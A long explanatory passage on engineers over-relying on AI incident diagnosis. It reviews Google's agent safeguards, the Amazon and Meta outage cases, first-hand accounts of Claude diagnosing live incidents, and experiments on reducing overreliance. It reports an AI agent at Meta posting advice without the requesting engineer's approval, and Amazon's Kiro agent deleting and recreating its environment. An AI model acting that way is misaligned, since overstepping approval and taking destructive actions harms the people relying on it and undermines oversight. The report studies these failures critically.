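Reliability engineers at Google take a different view. In *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues call it "counterproductive" to artificially preserve manual skills that can't keep up with the scale of the work. Companies hope AI will increase code output by up to four times. The Google engineers argue that people can't review that much code line by line, and that those who try will get tired and approve changes without reading them properly. They want engineers to design safety limits for AI agents, prepare the data for testing them and supervise their behaviour.

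Google lets an agent called AI Operator repair minor incidents by itself, but a person must approve critical operations. Separate software checks each proposed change for safety, and engineers can stop all the agents at once in an emergency.

Google also reports an A/B test in which AI-written hypotheses about the cause of an incident reduced average time to mitigation by 10%. If Google assigned cases at random, as is normal in an A/B test, this is stronger evidence than Meta's much larger before-and-after figure, although Papapanagiotou and colleagues give few details. A person still had to approve and carry out the repair, so the result does not show that engineers can do without manual skills.

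Other statements from the company are less absolute. In Google's *Matt Zelesko and the Future of SRE*, the head of its reliability teams says engineers should still understand production systems, though at a higher level than today, and suggests that AI could help teach them. He also expects them to be on call much less. *AI in SRE*, a shorter article by Malesevic and Heiser, requires every agent to have an automated or manual backup, though a manual backup is useful only if someone can still do the agent's work.

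The two sides differ most over what happens when an agent can't find the cause. AI Operator then passes the incident to an engineer along with a record of its investigation. InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response*, which reports on a discussion that included Reed's company, describes the "Leftover Principle", in which automation takes over the routine work and leaves people with the hardest problems. Engineers then have fewer ordinary incidents to learn from but remain responsible for the difficult ones. The agent's record could save them time or lead them into the same mistaken search.

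A rough calculation suggests that practice can be worthwhile even if an AI handles most incidents well. The engineer in the earlier example faces five misdiagnosed incidents a year, and diagnosing each one takes 57 minutes with regular practice and 115 minutes without it. If four two-hour game days a year provided enough practice, they would take eight hours of work and save almost five hours of outage. Reed mentions incidents that cost $1,000 a minute, and at that rate the saving would be about $290,000.

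Even with practice, an engineer couldn't restart thousands of machines one by one fast enough in an outage, so Google has good reason to automate such work. But Google's plan still depends on people who can judge whether a diagnosis is right, because the company tests its agents against incidents that human experts have verified.

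## Outages and data exposures that followed AI advice

In March 2026, Amazon and Meta each confirmed an incident in which an employee had followed wrong advice from an AI tool. Amazon's affected its shopping website, and Meta's exposed data to staff who had no permission to see it. The Amazon tool drew on an internal wiki, and the Meta tool answered a question on a staff forum. Neither incident is known to have involved diagnosing live telemetry, but the cases are still useful because both companies have partly explained how an engineer came to act on wrong advice.

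### Amazon and the outdated wiki

Amazon's retail site had four high-severity incidents in one week, according to Roytburg's (2026) *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, which recounts a story first reported by the *Financial Times*. During one of them, on 5 March, shoppers could not check out, see prices or access their account details for six hours. A document for a 10 March meeting originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of the previous year. Someone deleted that reference before the meeting, according to the *Financial Times*, which saw both versions.

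The next day, Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon also wrote that the cause was unrelated to AI, because its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have. That makes sense only if "cause" means why the error spread, not why the engineer made it. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, mocks the reply but also blames a lack of safeguards against one person acting on bad information. He disagrees with Amazon mostly about whether the AI shares the blame.

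The two accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. Amazon's reply covers about a week of incidents, whereas the deleted line covered several months. "AI-assisted changes" is also a broader category than "AI-written code", because it includes changes that an engineer types by hand on an AI's advice.

Amazon has not said which outage the advice caused. Tom's Hardware reports that the company attributed the six-hour disruption to a faulty code deployment. Bad advice could have led to that deployment, but no public evidence connects the two. NDTV links one of the outages to Amazon's coding assistant, Q, but does not establish that Q was the tool that read the wiki.

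Accounts also differ on what Amazon changed afterwards. The company denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. NDTV describes a 90-day "code safety reset" in which changes to 335 critical systems need two reviews. Both could be true if the reviews apply to all engineers, whether or not they use AI.

### Meta and the unapproved reply

At Meta, an employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and another engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyse it. The Information, which first reported the incident and had seen Meta's internal report, wrote that the agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. An employee acted on the answer, and staff had unauthorised access to company and user data for almost two hours, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026). Meta gave the incident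 its second-highest severity rating.

Later reports differ on the details. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that the exposure lasted over two hours and implies that the person who had asked the question followed the advice. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* mentions only "a second employee". None of them describes the question, the agent's recommendation or the change that exposed the data.

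Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton told The Verge that no user data was mishandled. Clayton said the agent had only given a bad answer, which a person could also have done. A footer identified the answer as a bot's, and the employee's own reply in the thread confirmed that they knew this. Clayton added that the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the answer had known better or done other checks.

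The Verge points out that a person might have tested the answer before sharing it, though colleagues also give each other bad advice. The agent also bypassed the engineer who had requested the analysis by posting without approval. That engineer might have caught the mistake, or might have pasted the answer into the forum without reading it.

### Where each chain broke

| Step | Amazon | Meta |
|---|---|---|
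| Source | Failed: the wiki was out of date | Unknown |
| Advice | Failed: inaccurate | Failed: inaccurate, and posted without approval |
| Check | Unknown | Failed, according to Meta |
| Action | Unknown | A change, not described publicly, that exposed data |
| Limits on the damage | Failed: the error spread too far | Unknown, except that the exposure lasted about two hours |

Amazon's word "inferred" could mean that the tool accurately repeated an old instruction or that it drew a wrong conclusion from the page. If it repeated the instruction, an engineer who followed a link to the wiki would have found the advice confirmed. To discover the mistake, the engineer would have had to check the page's age or the system's current state. Amazon says it has updated its guidance, but it has not said whether it has corrected the wiki or how many other outdated pages the tool can read.

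Restricting the agent's permissions would not necessarily have prevented the Meta incident, because the employee who followed its advice used their own access. Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, told ITPro that the agent needed no privileged access, only a person who trusted its output.

By contrast, Amazon's coding agent Kiro acted by itself in December 2025 when it deleted and recreated the environment it was working in, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon blames misconfigured access controls and says the disruption affected only a cost-tracking service in one region.

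### Automation bias or an ordinary mistake?

Both engineers appear to have made a commission error by acting on wrong advice. Calling this automation bias also implies that they trusted the advice more, or checked it less, because it came from a machine. To establish that, we would need to know what they would have done with the same advice from another source.

The Amazon engineer could have made the same mistake by reading the outdated wiki page directly. Engineers were following old documentation long before language models existed. The AI tool may have made the mistake more likely by leaving out signs of the page's age, such as the date of its last edit, or it may have made no difference. Amazon hasn't said what the engineer saw or checked.

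The case for automation bias is somewhat stronger in the Meta incident, because the company says other checks would have prevented it. Clayton's point that the employee knew about the bot doesn't count against this explanation, since the students in Skitka's flight experiment also knew their aid could be wrong. But the question had gone to a forum of colleagues, and the employee might have followed a colleague's answer just as readily. The employee may also have assumed that the engineer who ran the agent had approved its answer, in which case the employee was partly trusting a person.

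Whether it was unreasonable to skip the check depends on what the employee knew at the time. Suppose a check takes five minutes and catches 80% of errors, and the AI is right 99% of the time. By the earlier formula, checking saves time on average if a wrong answer wastes more than 625 minutes, or a little over ten hours. An incident this severe probably takes more staff time than that, even before counting other harm. But if the change looked routine and nothing suggested it could expose data, skipping the check may have been a reasonable decision despite the outcome.

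### Outages after patches for flaws that AI found

AI may also have contributed to a larger group of outages in November 2026, even if its reports were correct. Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, reports that a spokesperson for US Senator Mark Warner's team linked botched security patches to outages at banks and in an internal National Security Agency communications system. The patches were for flaws that AI had helped to find. Companies were hurrying to fix such flaws before attackers could use them, and Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully.

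An AI can correctly identify a flaw without predicting what else a fix will break. Amit Shah, the head of an AI company, said that the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems it would affect. Forlini writes that it is unclear what information the people who approved the patches had from the AI. If the AI only found the flaws, the failure was in the testing, but if it also recommended the patches or exaggerated their urgency, the people who approved them may have relied on it too much.

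### First-hand accounts of AI diagnosis in live incidents

No company appears to have published a first-hand report of a wrong AI diagnosis that prolonged an outage, and the incident stories Reed collected are second-hand. But engineers have described live incidents in which an AI diagnosis helped, and one has described a mistake his AI kept making.

In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk about keeping Anthropic's models online, Palcuie recalls a rise in server errors on New Year's Eve. He asked Claude to investigate, and it traced the errors to requests that each contained exactly 22 images. It then found that about 200 accounts had started sending such requests at roughly the same time. They belonged to a batch of about 4,000 accounts with matching email addresses, and most accounts in the batch had not yet sent anything. Claude concluded this was fraud. Palcuie says he would have treated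 the errors as a software bug and would not have called in the team that handles account abuse. Claude's diagnosis therefore changed a triage decision, though he doesn't say how much sooner the incident ended.

In another incident, a colleague who had been on the team for two or three months used Claude to find the line of code behind a series of crashes. Palcuie, searching by hand, had not finished reading two pages of logs by then.

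Claude did much worse when the servers lost a cache of intermediate results, which saves them from processing the same text again. Without the cache, they have a lot of work to redo. On Palcuie's graphs, requests roughly double at the moment errors appear. Claude diagnosed a rise in demand every time and recommended adding servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. He can add a written instruction about this failure, but he expects the model to keep mistaking correlation for cause in other situations.

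Of these accounts, this one comes closest to automation bias in on-call work, because Claude was reading live telemetry and its wrong answer suggested a plausible remedy. Palcuie recognised the mistake, so he doesn't report a delay, but he warns that someone new to the team would immediately believe the capacity explanation. If he is right, new engineers could benefit most from the AI in an incident like the crashes, but it could also harm them most in one like the lost cache. His criticism carries some weight because he works for the company that makes the model.

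Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses* (2026) describes a database query that overloaded the company's systems. Its AI assistant identified the part of the application responsible after 8 minutes, and the on-call engineers reached the same conclusion after 28. But the assistant ran in the background while the engineers investigated separately, so there is no evidence that its speed shortened the outage. Reading its report immediately could have saved the engineers at most 20 minutes of diagnosis, minus the time needed to check it. They might also have avoided some of the restarts and release rollbacks they tried.

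The assistant gave its answer a confidence of 0.91, but one correct diagnosis can't show whether its confidence scores are reliable. Grafana Labs sells the assistant and chose which incident to describe, though it did disclose that AI had written the faulty query, which had passed automated tests and a thorough human review.

Jones (2025) describes an incident in a service he knew well. Within minutes of his pager going off, an automated investigation had identified behaviour and recent changes that he says he would never have considered. It found, for example, that some of the service's own retries were slowing its recovery. He does not estimate how much time this saved.

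### What case reports can establish

A single confirmed case is enough to show that engineers sometimes act on wrong AI advice about live systems. To learn how often this happens, we would also need to know how many times engineers followed AI advice without trouble and, for comparison, how often they make similar mistakes when relying on colleagues, documentation or their own judgment. Neither Amazon nor Meta has published these figures.

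The share of outages that involve AI doesn't show whether AI advice is riskier than other advice. If Amazon's one case was among the four incidents that week, AI advice played a part in a quarter of them. But if engineers consult an AI about a quarter of their changes, we should expect the same share even when its advice is no worse than anyone else's. Engadget reports that Amazon's leaders set a target of 80% weekly use for Kiro alone. With AI tools so widely used, some will be involved in outages by coincidence, as Amazon said of the December disruption. Coincidence is a weaker explanation in the wiki case, because Amazon itself says the engineer followed wrong advice.

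The public cases are also unrepresentative. Amazon explained its incident after a newspaper reported on the outages, and Meta's became public through a leak. Vendors, meanwhile, like to publish successes. A wrong diagnosis that delays a team by 20 minutes is unlikely to appear in either kind of account, although such delays may be far more common.

Reports of even well-known cases usually lack the details needed to explain them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* argues that incident reporting based on public data leaves out useful but sensitive information, such as an agent's reasoning. In the Amazon case, the engineer's question, the tool's full answer and the wiki page would show whether the tool misread the page or repeated what it said, but not what the engineer would have done without the tool.

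AI may also make these records less reliable. Palcuie has Claude draft reports after incidents. He finds the drafts readable and convincing but thinks Claude settles on one cause too quickly. He asks colleagues not to share a draft until someone has reviewed it, because he has seen false accounts of incidents spread through unchecked documents. An AI tool could later retrieve such a report and base its advice on it, much as Amazon's did with the old wiki. His team now tells Claude to mark anything it is unsure about, and treats the report as unofficial until a person has resolved every mark.

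## Tests of ways to reduce overreliance

Researchers have found several ways to make people follow wrong AI advice less often, but they have tested hardly any of them on people who run computer systems. Most of these safeguards also take time, which matters little in a laboratory, but in the shop's outage an extra minute of thought would mean another minute of failed payments.

### The format of the explanation

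*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four ways of explaining an AI's recommendation to people triaging security alerts. The participants were 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Each saw 16 simulated alerts, four with each type of explanation, and judged whether each alert was a real threat, a harmless anomaly or a false positive.

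The confidence display used bars and colours to show how likely the AI was to be right. The prose format gave the reasoning in two or three sentences. The counterfactual format described what would have changed the recommendation; for example, the alert would have had a lower priority if its source had not been on a list of known threats. The hybrid showed a confidence bar, and users could open the reasoning underneath.

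| Format | Right judgments | Time per alert | Workload (0–100) | Self-reported trust (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 | 54.2 |
| Prose | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 | 62.7 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 | 71.4 |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 | 77.9 |

Prose was the fastest format, but novices sometimes accepted it uncritically. Counterfactuals took about five seconds longer, a delay that hardly matters in an outage. Participants also found them the most demanding format, and that extra effort might matter during an outage.

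A counterfactual could help the shop's engineer by showing what evidence would refute the diagnosis. A report that attributed the failure to the 14:09 release might include a note that the release would be an unlikely cause if servers still running the old version were failing too. But the recommendations in the experiment followed fixed rules, so the software could calculate what would have changed them. When a language model chooses its own queries, its account of what it would have concluded from different data is only a guess.

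The experiment can't show that any of these formats reduces overreliance. It had no unaided group, so even the hybrid format may have been no better than working without AI. Rajhans also doesn't report how often the AI was wrong or give separate results for those alerts. If the AI was right about 82% of the alerts, a participant could have matched the hybrid group's score by copying every recommendation.

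The trust score in Rajhans only shows how much people said they trusted the AI. The paper treats it as a measure of calibration, but that would mean checking whether trust was high when the AI was right and low when it was wrong. Participants changed their minds most often after reading the hybrid explanation (23%), but that count doesn't distinguish corrections from new mistakes.

Even the differences in accuracy are less certain than the reported statistics suggest. Each alert accounts for 25 percentage points of a participant's score for a format. Yet the published test result implies that, after allowing for differences between people and between formats, scores varied by only about nine points, less than half the variation that chance alone would normally produce. Rajhans describes the resulting design advice as preliminary and calls for larger studies.

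Other experiments give little reason to expect that explanations alone will reduce overreliance. In *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023) tested several kinds of explanation in a game and a simulated radiology task. People finished sooner with explanations, but automation bias did not fall and sometimes rose.

### Evidence that is quick to check

An explanation may fail to reduce overreliance because checking it takes as much effort as solving the problem. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this idea with mazes. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested an answer. For some participants, the AI also highlighted its route, and a wrong route always passed through a wall.

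The highlighted route did not measurably reduce overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but it did in mazes of 50 by 50, presumably because following a coloured line there took much less effort than searching for the way out.

Showing the route reduced overreliance only when the route was easy to follow. When a written list of moves ("left, up, right") replaced the coloured line, people accepted wrong suggestions about as often as they did with no explanation. In a small follow-up, the line changed colour after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. Raising the reward for each correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance, which suggests that people weigh the effort of checking against what they would lose by making a mistake.

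Most AI diagnoses are closer to the list of moves than to the coloured line through the maze, because the engineer has to turn each sentence into a query before checking it. The checks are also less conclusive. A path that crosses a wall is clearly wrong, but every fact in the report that blames the 14:09 release can be true even if the release didn't cause the failure.

Huawei's *Log-Insight* is meant to make diagnoses easier to check by comparing logs from failed and successful requests. A value counts as a clue if it appears in more than 1% of the error logs and is more than three times as common there as in the success logs. Its report shows the exact percentages, so engineers don't have to rely on the language model's summary of them.

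In one incident, the address of one machine appeared in 15.3% of error logs and 0.0% of success logs. Suppose there were 2,000 error logs and 50,000 success logs. An engineer could search the logs for that address and should find it in 306 of the errors and none of the successes. A healthy machine would almost certainly have handled some requests successfully, so the clue is worth following. But the address is missing from the other 1,694 errors, so this machine can't be the whole explanation.

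According to Log-Insight's developers, an engineer can verify such figures in under 30 seconds. By the earlier formula, a check that short would be worthwhile even for a tool that is right 95% of the time, if it caught most of the errors. It might not, because it confirms the percentages and not the diagnosis. In the same incident, the model wrote that one version of the client software was "responsible for 26.5% of errors", but the statistics showed only that this version appeared in 26.5% of the error logs and in none of the success logs.

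Showing the clues in full can also expose the model's mistakes. In tests on 11 past incidents, the correct cause was among the top three suggestions in over 90% of runs. In some of the less successful runs, the software had found the right clue, but the model gave more weight to a different explanation. An engineer who read the list of clues could have noticed the right one.

The method suits failures that affect a particular machine, version or group of customers. In the shop's incident, address lookups timed out because too few connections were available. Those failures may have been spread evenly across customers and servers, in which case Log-Insight might have found no clue. Its developers report no experiment comparing how often engineers accept wrong diagnoses with and without the percentages.

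### Links to sources and visible contradictions

Links are a more common way to let people check an answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested links with 308 adults recruited online, using general-knowledge questions that most people get wrong. Participants saw an AI's answer alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both. The table shows how often they gave the same answer as the AI.

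| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong, while links helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Most AI diagnoses already come with an explanation, so the closest comparison is between the second and fourth rows. Adding links to an explanation reduced agreement with wrong answers by about six percentage points.

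The effect may have been small because 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When people opened one, they took about a minute longer and answered 60% of questions correctly, compared with 49% when they did not. They chose whether to click, so part of that difference in accuracy may be because more careful people were more likely to open links.

The linked pages were mostly accurate, so they often contradicted the AI's wrong answers. Links in an incident report may instead support a wrong diagnosis, as in the report that blames the 14:09 release. A link to every configuration and code change in the previous hour would be more useful there, because the engineer could see the 14:02 edit.

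Participants also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (70% of the time, compared with 83% when it did not). One response gave Brazil's share of South America's population as more than two thirds, then listed 213 million people for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, so differences between the questions could explain part of the gap.

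An incident tool could create a similar warning by investigating twice and showing where the two reports disagree. The warning would not appear if both runs made the same mistake, as Claude did when it repeatedly mistook a lost cache for a rise in demand. *Dissenting Explanations*, by Reingold, Shen and Talati, proposes deliberately adding an explanation that argues for a different answer. For the shop, a second report could make the best case that the release did not cause the outage. The engineer would then have to read two reports during an outage, and the dissenting one would be a distraction whenever the original diagnosis was right.

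### Checking the claims before an engineer reads them

Software can do part of the checking without using any of the engineer's time. Liu and Gao showed that false notes about code can mislead language models. The first remedy to show a benefit in their tests was rewording reassuring notes as claims that still needed verification. When the notes were falsely reassuring, this raised one model's accuracy in judging the code from 64% to 82%, but on a new set of examples the gain shrank to seven percentage points and could have been due to chance.

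A separate checking step worked better. The model checked each note against the code in its own request and marked it as confirmed, refuted or unclear. It then audited the code with the refuted notes clearly labelled. In a test Liu and Gao planned in advance, accuracy rose from 54% to 66% for one model and from 78% to 84% for another, though the second increase could be due to chance.

When the researchers directly asked the first model to check false reassurances, it refuted 76% of them, so it had often been misled because it hadn't checked. But it also refuted 45% of true warnings. An incident tool with the same tendency might correctly reject a false claim that the address service is healthy, but also reject a real sign that the service has run out of connections. Meta has not reported how Diviner's similar review step affects engineers' decisions.

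### Confidence scores

A reliable confidence score would help engineers decide which diagnoses to check and which to ignore, but ARGUS's label doesn't measure how likely a diagnosis is to be right. In *PACE-LM*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate that probability for diagnoses of Microsoft's cloud incidents. Their method works with any diagnostic model because it needs only the incident description and the finished diagnosis.

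1. The software retrieves past incidents that resemble the current one, about 15 on average, with their known causes.
2. GPT-4 writes several short analyses of whether these incidents provide enough evidence to judge the current one, then answers yes or no. The share of "yes" answers becomes an evidence score.
3. GPT-4 writes further analyses of the proposed diagnosis itself. It considers whether the diagnosis is true, how well past incidents support it and whether it is detailed enough to be useful, then rates it. The average rating becomes a diagnosis score.
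4. The software converts the two scores into a percentage, using a formula fitted to 2,000 other incidents with known causes.

The second step matters because, when the past incidents gave GPT-4 little useful information, it tended to rate wrong diagnoses too high and correct ones too low.

Zhang and colleagues measured the results with the expected calibration error. They sorted the diagnoses into groups by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share of its diagnoses that were right. In symbols,

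ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *n*) · |*a*ₘ − *f*ₘ|,

where *n*ₘ is the number of diagnoses in group *m*, *n* is the total, *a*ₘ is the share that were right and *f*ₘ is the average confidence. Suppose a tool gives 60 diagnoses a confidence of 20% and 18 of them (30%) are right, and gives 40 diagnoses a confidence of 70% and 26 of them (65%) are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

On 3,000 test incidents, PACE-LM's error was 0.082 for diagnoses written by GPT-4, which were right 43% of the time. The diagnosis score alone, without fitting, had an error of 0.261. For diagnoses from four other set-ups with older models, PACE-LM's error was between 0.053 and 0.084. GPT-4 also decided which diagnoses counted as correct, but people reviewed those with a confidence of at least 80% and judged 86% of them clearly or very similar to the true cause.

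A low calibration error doesn't make a confidence score useful. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a tool can be perfectly calibrated by giving every prediction the same confidence, which doesn't show which predictions are more likely to be right. The table compares three perfectly calibrated scores for a tool that is right 44% of the time. It assumes that engineers check a diagnosis only when they expect checking to save time, and it uses the earlier figures: 40 minutes to diagnose by hand, five minutes to check, 80% of errors caught and an hour lost to each missed error.

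| Confidence scores | Average time per incident |
|---|---|
| 44% for every diagnosis | 34.1 min |
| 30% for 60 in 100, 65% for the rest | 33.3 min |
| 10% for half, 78% for half | 28.2 min |

The middle score saves less than a minute compared with having no useful score, although its calibration error would be just as low as the last one's. PACE-LM's scores may also be most useful for problems that have happened before, because the method can confirm those diagnoses most directly, but an experienced engineer may recognise such problems anyway.

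Methods for estimating a model's confidence have improved since 2023. *I-CALM* (2026) describes prompts that get usable confidence estimates from the model itself, although the wording matters. It also describes training methods that make those estimates more accurate. Researchers also increasingly treat declining to answer as a skill worth measuring. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* still calls the evidence on calibration mixed, and argues that a confidence estimate is useful mainly for guiding what an agent does next. For example, a diagnostic agent could fetch another trace or report that the cause is unknown, instead of printing "40% confident".

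Zhang and colleagues did not test whether their scores helped engineers make better decisions. Microsoft's (2024) review of about 50 papers found that first-person expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but", help reduce overreliance. Kim and colleagues note that only some ways of communicating uncertainty have worked. In Rajhans's study, 42% of participants said they glanced at the confidence displays but rarely looked at the details.

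### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach interrupts people by changing when they see the advice. Researchers call such interruptions cognitive forcing. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where it includes checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and a requirement to consider an alternative.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways to reduce overreliance on AI advice among 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice.

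| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right choices when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse on those meals than they would have alone. The three ways of forcing did not differ significantly. Adding a confidence percentage to the advice when the AI was unsure made no significant difference.

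Total accuracy was almost the same with and without forcing, so people must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that they chose correctly about 67% of the time in those cases, down from 72% without forcing. At those rates, forcing improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. Forcing could still be worthwhile with a more accurate tool if following a wrong diagnosis does more harm than rejecting a right one.

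People tended to dislike the designs that best reduced their overreliance, and rated the forcing versions as more complex. People who trusted and liked a system more also tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. Forcing helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than it helped those who don't. An engineer woken at 3 a.m. may be unwilling to do that work, even if they usually enjoy it.

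The delay need not be long in on-call work. Diviner typically takes seven minutes to produce its first useful hypothesis, so an engineer could write down a first guess while it runs. That would take a few seconds and show the company whether the AI had changed the engineer's mind. If the agent starts before the alert and its report is already waiting, hiding the report for even 30 seconds would delay the engineer, though not by much compared with the shop's 23-minute incident.

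Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce how much AI recommendations influenced judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* (2026), a review of how people use language models in decisions, mentions findings that forcing can make automation bias worse and that doctors can tire of repeated alerts. If a tool requires a written guess for every minor alert, engineers may start typing anything to get past it.

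A first guess can also lead people to reject good advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which 27 people answered a visual puzzle before learning that the AI disagreed. They switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least sure of their own and 36% of the time when they were most sure. This is sensible if confident people are usually right. But an engineer who is certain that the 14:09 release caused the outage might dismiss an AI diagnosis that correctly names the address service.

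People can also do part of the work without seeing the AI's answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers gave people 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Showing them the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy when the AI was right, but not meaningfully when it was wrong. The researchers did not find this imbalance when people instead answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the AI's answers. For the shop, the tool could ask the engineer whether servers on the old version are also failing before showing its diagnosis that the release is the likely cause. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports a similar benefit from partial explanations in route-finding and proofreading tasks. Both approaches leave more of the work to the engineer.

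### What remains to be tested on engineers

Only one of the safeguards in the table has been through an experiment with security analysts, and none with on-call engineers.

| Safeguard | Who or what researchers tested | Likely cost during an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual or hybrid explanation | 12 security analysts and 12 students | A few seconds and more mental effort |
| Percentages from error and success logs | Past incidents, with feedback from engineers | About 30 seconds per clue |
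| Links to sources | People recruited online | About a minute if the engineer opens them |
| Separate check of each claim | Language models | More computing and a short delay |
| Calibrated confidence score | Past incidents, with no engineers | Almost none |
| Deciding before seeing the advice | Mostly people recruited online | The time needed to form a first guess |

Three other safeguards appear to have no published test with engineers using AI diagnoses. The simplest is a second reviewer who forms an opinion without reading the AI's report. In Skitka's flight experiment, adding a second person made no significant difference, but both people watched the same screen, so an independent reviewer might do better. At night, it could take ten minutes to wake a colleague and explain the problem. A company could require a second review only for remedies that are hard to undo, such as deleting data,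 and let the engineer roll back a release alone.

Practice drills, which Reed recommends, add no work during an incident. A company would need to compare teams with and without drills to find out whether they help engineers catch the AI's mistakes. Teaching people about AI may not be enough, since wrong advice still appeared to lower the scores of the physicians in Pakistan who had taken a course on AI. That trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

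The remaining safeguard is to plant wrong diagnoses in drills or replays of old incidents. The tool would present a mistake that a model really made, and the company would record whether the engineer caught it. This could counteract the complacency that sets in when errors are rare. The engineer in the earlier example sees about five wrong diagnoses a year, and one planted mistake a month would add 12.

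Planted mistakes would also let a company measure what share of wrong diagnoses its engineers catch. A team of eight would produce 96 results a year, enough to estimate that share to within about ten percentage points. The estimate would probably be too high, because engineers who know they are in a drill may check more carefully than usual. Planting mistakes in live incidents would give a more realistic figure, but any that engineers missed could prolong an outage.
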